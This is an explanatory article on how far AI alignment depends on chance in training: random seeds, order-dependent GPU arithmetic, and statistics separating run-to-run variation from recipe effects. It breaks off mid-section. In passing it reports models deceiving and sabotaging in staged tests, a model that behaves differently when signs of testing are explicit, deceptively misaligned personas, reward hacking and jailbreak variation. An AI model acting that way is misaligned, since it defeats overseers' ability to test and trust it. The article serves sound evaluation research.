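# How much of AI alignment depends on chance in the training run

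## What does it mean to say that alignment is partly luck?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to behave as the people who build and use them intend. Developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback rather than programming their behaviour directly, and the training software makes many random choices. Two training runs with the same data, code and settings can therefore produce models that behave differently in situations the training did not cover, and one may do harmful things more often than the other. A developer whose model behaves well may have found a good method, or may just have been lucky.

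### How developers make a language model

Most of the evidence comes from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the outputs score better on some measure.

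In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model processes an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as a sum, over every position t in the text, of log P(x_t | x_<t), the log of the probability the model gives token x_t given all the tokens before it. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about the world but has little tendency to follow instructions. If it receives a question, it may well continue with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

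Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects instructions paired with good responses and trains the model on the same next-token objective, applied only to the responses. More generally, fine-tuning means any further training of a trained model on a smaller dataset. It takes little compute, which is why so many experiments on misalignment use it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own response, something scores it, and the algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In the version with human feedback, which *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes in an appendix, a second model supplies the score as a stand-in for human judgement. In other versions, a program supplies the score, for example by checking whether the model's code passes its tests.

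A training recipe is everything a developer specifies, including the data, architecture, objective and settings. A training run is one execution of the recipe from start to finish, and it produces one model. The recipe leaves some details open, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the examples. Software sets these with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns one starting number, the random seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Changing the seed changes the starting weights and the order of the data, even though the recipe stays the same.

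*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) at first compared training recipes by their scores and treated the lower-scoring recipe as worse. That comparison only works if a second run of the same recipe would return the same score, which had not been checked. The paper then reran one recipe with new seeds and held everything else fixed, including the way the model picks its answers. The scores still varied, with a spread roughly twice the 3.4-point margin of error for a test of 1,000 questions.

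*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) covers far more runs, with 186 experiments of 100 seeds each. The models classified images and forecast time series, so the study does not measure harmful conduct, but it does show how a recipe's results vary over many runs. The scores often did not form a bell curve. Some distributions had long tails of unusually bad runs, and among the image models a good average did not predict a narrow spread. A developer who sees only one run from such a recipe could easily miss the tail.

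The same thing happens in small language models. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish model with 151 million weights. One recipe, trained with three different random seeds, scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 on helpfulness, while the last fourteen versions of the model, from every recipe the project had tried, ranged only from 75 to 82. The write-up concludes that "two seeds cannot separate a recipe from a lottery at this scale". These results don't establish whether the same holds at larger scales.

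### What counts as misaligned

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines an AI system as misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. The mildest cases are ordinary errors, such as a false statement that the model presents as fact. In more serious cases, a model exploits a loophole or conceals information because that serves some objective. The most serious case would be a lasting goal that is incompatible with human control. According to CSIS, researchers have seen models deceive and sabotage in staged tests but have not demonstrated such lasting goals in deployed frontier models.

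People who worry about catastrophe mostly have the far end in mind, and they treat misalignment as a yes-or-no property, meaning that a model either has such a goal or doesn't. Experimenters nearly always measure a rate instead. They ask the model a set of questions, sample many answers, and have another language model grade each answer for alignment and for coherence (whether it makes sense). The misalignment rate is the share of answers that fall on the wrong side of a cut-off.

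The measured rate of misalignment depends on the model, but also on the questions, the judge and the cut-offs that researchers choose. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also uses a cut-off of 30 for alignment, but accepts any answer that scores above 50 for coherence. A nasty, slightly garbled answer that scores 20 for alignment and 60 for coherence would therefore count as misaligned only in the second study. That study sensibly uses two judges from different model families and checks whether its ranking of models holds under other cut-offs.

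Such a rate also doesn't directly measure a model's goals. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as a problem of inference. A test observes a finite number of interactions, and if a model's behaviour can depend on signs that a test is under way, two models with quite different dispositions can produce identical results. To show that such dependence is possible, the paper includes a small fine-tuned model that complies when the signs of a test are explicit and diverges when they are only implicit. Santos-Grueiro still considers tests useful because they find real failures and put bounds on behaviour under the conditions tested. But run-to-run differences in a misalignment rate are evidence about behaviour on tests, and inferring that the models have different goals requires a further argument.

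### A die and a face-down card

The same probability can describe two different situations. A fair die that is about to be thrown has a one in six chance of landing on six. If a card with a number from one to six printed on it lies face down, the probability that the number is six is also one in six for someone who knows nothing else about the card. That person could find out the card's number by looking at it, but no amount of study would improve their forecast for the die. A second throw of the die may also give a different result, while the number on the card stays the same however often someone turns it over.

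Uncertainty about the die is called aleatory, from *alea*, Latin for a dice game, and uncertainty about the card is called epistemic, from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. Many real questions involve both. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes a detector that sometimes raises false alarms. Engineers may not know the false alarm rate, but they can learn more about it by testing. Even with a good estimate, they still cannot say whether a false alarm will occur today.

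A training recipe resembles the detector. Its failure probability, θ, is the long-run share of its runs that would produce a misaligned model. If misalignment is measured as a rate, defining θ first requires a threshold, such as "misaligned on more than 5% of answers in this test". Aleatory uncertainty is the uncertainty about the next model that would remain for someone who knew the recipe and its θ completely. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of θ.

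On one view, θ lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the outcome of each run is a matter of chance. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a scenario that could work this way. At the start of post-training, a model has learned from its pretraining text how an "AI assistant" tends to behave, and it could settle into either a genuinely aligned or a deceptively misaligned version of that character. Both would behave identically during training, so training could not correct a bad start. If small accidents determine which version the model settles into, the same recipe will sometimes produce one and sometimes the other. However, the paper does not discuss the seed, and the scenario works just as well if the pretraining text pushes every run towards the same version.

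That second reading belongs to the other view, on which θ is either 0 or 1 and nobody knows which. The recipe either always works or always fails, so a rerun would give the same result. Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability* retells a puzzle of Laplace's with the same structure, in which a coin is known to be biased but nobody has said in which direction. If the probability of heads expresses a person's belief, it is one half, since nothing favours either side. If it is a property of the coin, we know only that it is not one half.

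The difference has consequences as soon as there is a second run. Take a forecaster who puts 10% on the next run going wrong.

- If the forecaster is sure that θ = 0.1, two runs both go wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. A failure in the first run leaves the forecast for the second at 10%.
- If the forecaster gives 10% to θ = 1 and 90% to θ = 0, both runs go wrong with probability 10%, and one failure makes the next one certain.
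- If the forecaster gives equal weight to θ = 0 and θ = 0.2, the forecast for the first run is again 10%. A failure rules out θ = 0, and the forecast for the second run rises to 20%.

The last case mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, as most honest forecasts probably do. A theorem by the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti, which the statistician David Spiegelhalter explains in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, supports this way of reasoning. If a person's probability for a series of events does not depend on their order, that person should reason as if each event had the same underlying chance, and should hold a spread of beliefs about that chance. Training runs that differ only in their seeds fit this condition well. A forecaster can therefore use θ without deciding whether a computation that follows entirely from its seed involves any real chance.

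Researchers disagree about what to call the variation between seeds. Coakley and Gundersen call it aleatoric. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, classify variation from starting weights and data order as epistemic uncertainty, because they use "aleatoric" only for randomness in the data that a model is trying to predict. Both usages make sense for their own purposes, but they give the same variation opposite names, which readers comparing the papers will need to keep track of. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, call the way machine-learning researchers discuss the two ideas incoherent.

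### Answers, runs and recipes

Much confusion about luck in alignment comes from failing to distinguish between the randomness of a model's answers, the variation between training runs, and ignorance about the training method.

A finished model can answer the same question differently each time because the software picks each token partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switched between refusing and complying when given the same request again. At a common sampling setting (a "temperature" of 1.0), the average flip rate was 19.4%, and testing each request only once misclassified 7.6% of requests. The "random seeds" in the paper's subtitle control the sampling of answers, not training. Testers can get a better estimate by repeating each request more times. The model's weights stay the same, so this randomness doesn't show whether another training run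 would have produced a better model.

Run-to-run variation is the difference in misalignment rates that may remain between models trained with the same recipe after a tester has questioned each one often enough to estimate its rate reliably. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that some models showed a clear effect of harmful fine-tuning under one seed and no clear effect under another. Detecting this variation requires more than one training run.

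We would still be uncertain about the recipe even if every run came out the same. One good model is only weak evidence that the recipe is safe, since a recipe with θ = 0.3 also produces a good model seven times out of ten.

Suppose every run of one training recipe yields a model that misbehaves in 5% of its answers, while another recipe yields a perfectly behaved model in 19 runs out of 20 and a model that always misbehaves in the other. If answers from many runs were pooled, both recipes would have a misalignment rate of 5%. But a company that trains one model and releases it to millions of users faces quite different risks with each recipe, and it can't tell from the pooled rate alone which risk it faces.

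People can disagree about how much of the uncertainty over whether a recipe yields an aligned model is like the die and how much is like the card. At one extreme, nearly all of it is like the die. Recipes for advanced AI systems would then have values of θ well away from both 0 and 1, and a developer whose model turned out dangerous might have got a safe one from the same recipe with another seed. At the other extreme, seeds change only details, so either all of a recipe's runs produce aligned models or none do, and "a 10% chance of misalignment" is only a measure of the forecaster's uncertainty about which is true. People at the two extremes could give the same forecast for a single model and still disagree about whether training it again would help and how the risk adds up over many models.

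## Where does chance enter a training run?

Two runs of the same recipe can produce different models. Some of the differences between runs come from random choices built into the software, which the random seed determines. Others come from the way computers add numbers. The seed doesn't affect those, so two runs with the same seed can still produce different models.

### Random choices made on purpose

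Before pretraining, the software draws the starting weights at random, usually from a bell curve centred on zero. Fine-tuning mostly lacks this source of variation, because every run begins from the same pretrained model. One exception is a popular method that saves compute by freezing the model and training a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Part of the adapter usually starts with random values.

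The order of the training examples is random too. At each step, the algorithm takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which to change the weights to improve the score on that batch), and moves the weights a little that way. Shuffling changes which examples share a batch and which come early. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model built so that outsiders could check every step of its training. Three random number generators set the order of its data. One picks the kind of source (web, code, mathematics) that supplies the next document, another orders the files within each source, and a third orders the documents within each file.

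Some training runs also use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step so that the network doesn't depend on any single part. The random seed determines which part is switched off, and so affects the gradient.

Reinforcement learning adds the random sampling of answers, so two runs that start from the same model soon train on different text and collect different rewards. This changes the training data more than a new seed in pretraining, which mainly reorders existing text, and it matters most when a rare answer happens to exploit a flaw in the scoring. The effect on average scores can still be small. *WinDOM* (2026) reports three reinforcement-learning runs of a model that locates items on a computer screen. All three started from an identical file, and only the random numbers for the optimiser, the data order and the sampled answers differed. Accuracy varied by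 at most 0.9 percentage points on any of three tests.

### Sums that depend on their order

Computers store most numbers with a fixed count of digits and round after nearly every operation. The bfloat16 format, which is common in training, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, that leaves room only for even numbers. The number 257 lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. The result of a sum can then depend on the order of the additions:

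- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

The correct sum is 258, and adding in the first order loses both ones. Hardware usually keeps running totals in a 32-bit format with 24 binary digits of precision, which makes the errors much smaller but doesn't remove them. In that format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216.

A training step involves an enormous number of long sums, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits each one among many threads that work at the same time. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains why the order of addition varies. Some programs let each thread add its part to a shared total as soon as it is ready (an "atomic" addition), so the order depends on timing and can change between two runs on one machine. The number of GPUs also affects where the software splits a sum. Tuning software may choose between several programs for the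 same operation by timing them during the run, and those programs add in different orders.

Rhyner and colleagues split a model with 8 billion weights across four GPUs instead of two and changed nothing else. Some of its top next-token predictions changed, even before any training. With a 4-bit number format, 18 times as many predictions changed as with bfloat16. Developers are moving to such formats because they make training cheaper, so this source of variation may well grow.

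For these reasons, training runs with the same seed can still give different results. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes a small network that researchers trained 1,000 times on one machine, with ten passes through the data each time. Each run produced a different set of weights. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) reports considerable variation between training runs of a Go-playing program with the same seed.

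The same seed can give different random numbers on different machines. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from one seed, because each has its own generator.

### What it costs to repeat a run exactly

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism from bitwise reproducibility, two goals that people often confuse. Determinism means getting the same result every time on the same machine and software. Bitwise reproducibility means getting the same result, down to the last binary digit, on different kinds of hardware.

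Determinism requires a fixed order for every sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese language model, describes a method in which each group of threads writes to its own storage area and the software then adds up the contents in a set order. The report describes the slowdown as "minimal". But according to *DASH* (2026), the deterministic mode of a widely used program for attention, one of the main operations in a language model, can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported overheads of up to 746% for some image networks and GPUs. Even so, *DASH* describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry.

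Reinforcement learning is harder to make reproducible, because developers often use one program to generate answers and another to update the weights. The two programs add numbers in different orders, so they assign different probabilities to the same tokens. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents a method that makes these probabilities match exactly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reviews related work that stops a model's output from depending on the other requests the hardware handles at the same moment. The first version of that work reduced throughput by about 61.5%. A later version reduced it by about 34%, and its developers extended it to make reinforcement learning fully reproducible.

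Reproducibility across hardware has been the expensive part. For OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues had to fix

- the order of addition within each GPU and between machines,
- the order of the data, whatever the number of machines,
- the random numbers, by computing each one directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, and
- small conventions on which chips differ, such as whether a multiplication followed by an addition rounds once or twice.

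The result ran about five times slower than optimised standard software. CertiSum computes sums exactly, so the order of addition doesn't affect them. It increased the time per step by 11.8% to 60.5% on larger inputs, and training stayed identical on AMD and NVIDIA chips over a 200-step test.

A developer who accepts these drawbacks can recreate a particular model. That helps with debugging and audits, but the choice of seed is still arbitrary, and a different seed would give a different model.

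### How a difference in the last digit grows

The initial differences are tiny. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) measured a 0.003% change in the output of one operation. Such a change can matter because every training step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

Suppose two runs differ by a small amount δ in one direction among the weights. Let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and let h be the curvature of the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) in that direction. After one step of plain gradient descent, the difference is roughly

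δ_new = (1 − ηh) × δ

If ηh lies between 0 and 2, the difference shrinks. If h is negative, the difference grows as the runs slide down different sides of a ridge. If ηh is greater than 2, the valley is so steep that each step overshoots the bottom, and the difference grows and changes sign at every step.

Summers and Dinneen trained a network to sort small pictures into ten classes, then trained it again after changing a single weight by the smallest amount the number format allows, for instance from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two networks' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data and by 10.42 points after three. By the end of training, both were about 90% accurate.

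They also varied each source of randomness separately, with 100 runs per source:

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Pictures on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of examples | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Rounding in the GPU library | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All sources together | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One weight, by one binary digit | 0.21 | 10.6% |

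The effects of the different sources of chance do not add together, and the smallest possible change to a run has nearly the same effect as completely new starting weights. This was also true of a small language model, but not of networks with no hidden layer. Their loss has a single minimum, so the original run and the changed run both end there.

The sources of chance may not be interchangeable in shorter training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that when training lasted only one pass through the data, varying just one of the three sources it studied gave 25% to 40% less variance than varying all three. Fine-tuning is usually short, so the same may be true there.

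The table also shows that a stable average can hide a lot of disagreement between runs. Zhuang and colleagues found that overall accuracy barely moved between runs, while accuracy on single classes varied much more. In a test on photographs of faces, variation was largest for the groups with few positive examples. Coakley and Gundersen cite an earlier study in which hardware and software noise alone shifted overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and accuracy on one class by up to 52.4%. Harmful behaviour is also rare in most models, so a steady average score is poor evidence that the rate of harmful behaviour is steady.

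Average loss varies little between repeated pretraining runs of a language model. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) reports three runs of the same recipe for each of two models, with a trillion tokens per run. The final losses differed by less than 0.07%. Similar losses don't establish whether the resulting models also behave alike on safety tests.

### When small disturbances matter

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) examined when during training a run is sensitive to small changes in its weights. They trained a network partway, copied it, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. Both copies then continued training with the same data order and the same random numbers, on deterministic software. Without the change, the copies stayed identical to the end, so any difference between them came from the change alone.

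Most of the experiments used an image network with about 25,000 training steps. The nudges ranged from 10% to 0.01% of the size of the initial weights, and an even smaller one changed only a single weight. Some pointed in the direction of an extra training step, and others in random directions. At the very start of training, even the nudge to one weight, which was smaller than ordinary hardware noise, reliably made the copies diverge.

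The same nudges had much less effect only 0.5% of the way through training (roughly 125 steps). By the halfway point, only nudges of 10% still had a measurable effect.

Kwok and colleagues measured the difference between the finished copies in four ways.

1. They computed the distance between the two sets of weights.
2. They computed the loss barrier. If θ and θ′ are here the weights of the two copies (and not failure probabilities) and L is the loss, the barrier is the largest value of L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′) for α between 0 and 1. It measures how much worse a blend of the two networks does than the networks themselves. A barrier of zero suggests that both lie in the same valley of the loss.
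3. They computed the barrier again after reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other. Reordering neurons doesn't change what a network computes, so two equivalent networks can look far apart. The matching did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions.
4. They compared the activity inside the two networks on the same inputs and expressed the difference as an angle. Earlier and larger nudges gave larger angles.

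The simple formula for δ predicts exponential growth if it applies at every step with the same factor. Kwok and colleagues did not find exponential growth in either the distance or the barrier, so the formula explains why differences can grow but not how fast they grow.

Summers and Dinneen had reached a different conclusion about timing. When they kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes and then let them vary, the final accuracies were spread almost as widely as before. This may be partly because their noise continued until the end, while Kwok and colleagues gave a single nudge. The difference in what the two studies measured probably matters more. Two networks can lie in the same valley and still disagree about individual pictures, and Kwok and colleagues found differences in internal activity even where the barrier was zero. So even if runs are especially sensitive early on,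 their behaviour may still change after that period.

The fine-tuning results matter more for alignment because most misalignment experiments start from a finished model. Pretrained image networks were far more stable than new ones, and once pretraining was complete, nudges of up to 1% left barriers of about zero. Language models were less predictable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model, with different amounts of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the highest barriers. They also fine-tuned OLMo, a model with a billion weights, on school mathematics problems, and in some cases it too was less stable after longer pretraining. They averaged these results over only two runs each. Barriers also don't measure conduct, so two models on opposite sides of one could be equally harmless.

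### Seeds and settings

A developer can also get a different model by changing a setting, such as the learning rate, batch size or adapter size. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) separates "randomness factors", such as initial weights and data order, from "systematic choices" of this kind. The choice of seed is arbitrary, because nobody has a reason to expect 43 to work better than 42. A developer picks a learning rate for its expected effect, and its effect may carry over to the next model.

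Changing the seed does not change θ, the failure probability from the previous section, but changing a setting may.

Settings also affect how much the seed matters. Kwok and colleagues found that a wider, shallower network and a slower build-up of the learning rate each made training less sensitive to small changes early on, though combining them did not remove the sensitivity. Their evidence on batch size is unclear, because the main text lists larger batches among the stabilising settings while an appendix reports higher barriers with them.

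The two kinds of change are easy to mix up in practice. Suppose a developer raises the learning rate by 1%, keeps the seed, and gets a better-behaved model. The new rate may be better, but it also altered every weight slightly at the first step, and in a sensitive run that can have the same effect as a new seed. Even with the same seed, changing the adapter size changes how many random starting values the software draws. To find out whether the setting helped, the developer has to train with several seeds at each setting and compare the two groups.

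Hardware falls somewhere between run-to-run variation and the training recipe. A company chooses how many GPUs to use based on cost and speed, without expecting the number to affect the model's character. If changing the number only alters the order of addition, it makes sense to count it as run-to-run variation, along with the seed. If the company also enlarges the batch to keep extra GPUs busy, it has changed the recipe.

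## How can the share due to chance be measured?

Researchers measure the seed's effect by training several models with the same recipe but different seeds, then asking each model enough questions to estimate its misalignment rate. Repeating this for several recipes shows how much the seed matters compared with the recipe. Statisticians call this a nested design because each answer belongs to one run and each run belongs to one recipe.

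### Splitting the variance

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. By the law of total variance, the variance of an outcome equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group averages.

Let Y be 1 if an answer is misaligned and 0 if it isn't. Let r be the misalignment rate of the model that gave the answer, and let m be the average of r over all the runs a recipe could produce. Applying the law twice gives

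Var(Y) = E[r(1 − r)] + E[Var(r | recipe)] + Var(m)

where E stands for an average.

- E[r(1 − r)] is answer noise, because a yes-or-no outcome with probability r has variance r(1 − r).
- E[Var(r | recipe)] is run-to-run variation, averaged over the recipes.
- Var(m) is the spread between the averages of different recipes.

With enough answers per model, answer noise hardly affects the estimate of each model's rate. The share due to chance in training is then the run-to-run variation divided by the sum of run-to-run variation and Var(m). A study can also split the variation into more levels. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) attributed 49% of the variance in how often jailbreaks worked on the models to the data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed.

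The share due to chance depends on which recipes are compared. If the recipes differ greatly, Var(m) is large and the share due to chance is small, even if runs of the same recipe vary just as much. The share also depends on which behaviour is measured. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, models trained from three seeds all reasoned in Greek every time, as intended, but they left out the requested answer line in 3% to 41% of responses, depending on the seed.

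### Five runs of one recipe

Suppose a researcher trains five models with the same recipe and asks each one 500 different questions. The misalignment rates are 2%, 3%, 2%, 19% and 4%.

1. The mean is 6%.
2. The rates differ from the mean by −4, −3, −4, +13 and −2 percentage points. The squares of these add up to 214. Dividing by 4 (one less than the number of runs, because the mean comes from the same data) gives a variance of 53.5 and a standard deviation of 7.3 points.
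3. Even five identical models would show some spread, because 500 answers only give an estimate. The variance of a measured rate is r(1 − r)/500. In squared percentage points, that is 0.39 for a rate of 2% and 3.08 for a rate of 19%. The average over the five models is 1.04, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1 point.
4. Subtracting the variances gives 53.5 − 1.04 ≈ 52.5. The square root, about 7.2 points, is the estimated true spread between runs.

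So real differences between the models account for about 98% of the variance in the measured rates.

A developer who expects the mean rate of 6% will be wrong whichever of the five models they release, because four misbehave in 2% to 4% of answers and one in 19%. The standard deviation is not much better as a summary. Without the fourth run, the same calculation gives a true spread of about 0.6 points, so nearly all of the 7 points comes from a single model. Publishing the rate for every run is more informative. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) has a real example of a misleading average. One method lowered the rate of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) by 27.7 points on average, but the standard deviation was 28.6 points and the rate rose in about a fifth of the runs.

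The share due to chance also depends on whether the question is about models or single answers. For one of the 2,500 answers picked at random, the variance of the outcome is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. Answer noise makes up 0.0521 of that, or 92%, and differences between models make up the other 8%. Both 98% and 8% are correct, but a developer deciding whether to trust a particular model needs the 98% figure.

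Step 3 assumes that the answers are independent. Ten answers to each of 50 questions would give the researcher less information than 500 answers to different questions, because a model that misbehaves once on a question is likely to do so again. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) therefore splits the noise in a single model's score into variance from the choice of questions and variance from the sampling of answers. Assuming independence can make the margin of error much too small. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports a misalignment rate of 27.7% from 2,100 answers. If the answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about ±1.9 points. Nadaf instead treats the question as the unit, which gives an interval of 21.3% to 34.6%.

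A simple check is to collect more answers and see whether the differences between runs shrink. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which one model was better aligned even though it had learned the training data at least as well. The largest gap in alignment between such pairs kept shrinking as they enlarged the test, which suggests it was mostly noise.

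### Runs that are lucky with the test

Even a precise score can be misleading if the test happens to suit a particular run. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds with 30 seeds and tested them on a set of maps. Its analysis separates real differences between seeds, maps that are hard for every agent, maps that suit some seeds better than others, and noise from repeating the same test. Maps that are hard for every agent don't affect the comparison between seeds. But an agent can score higher than others because the test contains many maps that suit it, and it would lose that advantage on a new set of maps.

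Keller Jordan had developed a way to correct for this in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, using models that sort inputs into classes. For each of n test examples, let v be the variance, across runs, of whether the model gets that example wrong. If 30% of runs get it wrong, v is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Now suppose that a run's error on one example has no bearing on its errors on the others. The variance in test error between runs would then be the sum of all the v's divided by n². Any variance beyond that means that some runs are worse across the board. The estimate of the real variance is

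n/(n − 1) × (observed variance − sum of v / n²)

Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT, 1,000 times each, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The last column is calculated from the squares of the standard deviations.

| Model | Standard deviation of test error (points) | Estimated real standard deviation (points) | Real share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
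| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

With BERT-base, most of the difference in scores between seeds came from which examples were in the test. The top 15% of seeds on one set of examples scored only 0.09 points above average on another. With BERT-large, some runs did produce better models. Both models are small and old by current standards, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but they show that similar spreads of scores can have different causes.

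Jordan also trained 1,000 image classifiers. Their real accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on photographs like the training data and 0.257 percentage points on sketches. Alignment researchers worry most about unfamiliar situations, so they should be careful about using tests on familiar inputs to infer that runs behave alike.

### Chance and ignorance about θ

The five-run example measured a rate for each model. If the outcome is simply whether a run produces a misaligned model, the law of total variance separates aleatory from epistemic uncertainty. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, derive the split for classification, and it applies to any yes-or-no outcome. Let p be a forecaster's probability that the next run fails, which is the average of θ over the forecaster's beliefs about it. Then

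p(1 − p) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

The aleatory part, E[θ(1 − θ)], is the average squared error that a forecaster would still make after learning θ. The epistemic part, Var(θ), is how much learning θ would reduce the forecaster's average squared error.

The three forecasters from the first section all put 10% on the next run going wrong, so the total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for each of them.

| Belief about θ | Aleatory part | Epistemic part |
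|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0 or 0.2, equally likely | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 10% chance of 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

In the middle row, θ(1 − θ) is either 0 or 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so its average is 0.08. Both possible values of θ lie 0.1 from their mean, so Var(θ) is 0.1² = 0.01. In the bottom row, θ(1 − θ) is 0 in both cases, so all the uncertainty is epistemic.

Var(θ) also equals the probability that two runs both fail, minus p². In the bottom row that is 10% − 1% = 9%, and in the middle row it is 2% − 1% = 1%. Because this probability is about pairs of runs, you can't tell from a single model which forecaster is right.

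### How little a few runs reveal

Suppose n runs of a recipe all produce aligned models, and the tests are good enough to establish that. The probability of such a record is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for θ gives the 95% upper bound,

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If θ were any higher, a clean record would have less than a 5% chance of occurring.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on θ |
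|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

Bringing the bound below 1% would take 299 clean runs. Even ten full training runs of a large model would be extremely expensive.

A forecaster who already knows something about θ can learn faster. Someone who starts out thinking θ = 0 and θ = 0.2 are equally likely will, after ten clean runs, assign a probability of only about 10% to θ = 0.2. But that conclusion depends on having ruled out every other value in advance.

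One misaligned run among a handful also leaves θ very uncertain. If "misaligned" means a rate above 5%, one of the five runs in the worked example was misaligned, so the estimate of θ is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 72%.

Estimates of the spread between runs are also poor when there are few runs. Even if the rates follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the value calculated from three runs. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), fine-tuning meant to change a model's style also made its answers more stereotyped, by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points under three seeds. The paper sensibly gives the range and does not treat the standard deviation of these three numbers as a stable estimate.

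Researchers can estimate run-to-run variance more reliably by pooling repeated runs from several recipes. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) compared 16 recipes for small language models, with five runs of one recipe and two of each of the others. Half the squared difference between two runs of the same recipe estimates the variance, and averaging many such estimates gives a much steadier result. The pooled standard deviation of the loss was 0.0036. When they had only one run per recipe, the researchers had to guess the noise from the differences between recipes, by assuming that most changes to a recipe have no effect. This put the uncertainty of a single effect at 0.0102, whereas the repeated runs give about 0.0018.

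Pooling only works if every recipe has about the same run-to-run variance, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. If one recipe occasionally produces a very bad model and the others never do, the pooled figure will understate the risk from that recipe.

### Asking the same model again

Because retraining is expensive, researchers often repeat a cheaper step instead. In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models to answer sensitive requests more helpfully, but could not afford to retrain them all with several seeds. Instead, they generated answers to 50 prompts five times for two of the models. They acknowledge that this measures sampling variance and doesn't replace retraining.

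In the worked example, asking the first model another 500 questions would nearly always give a rate between 1% and 3%, so it wouldn't reveal that another seed gives 19%. The same contrast appeared in practice in the Korean study, where testing one model twice in the same session changed its score by 0.013 points, but the effects of the three training runs differed by up to 0.676 points.

For large models, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes a different substitute, which is to measure how much the score varies between the last few saved versions of the model in a single run. These versions at least have different weights, but they share all of early training, so comparing them can't show whether a different start would have produced a different result.

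The same distinction matters for interpreting a prominent study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance

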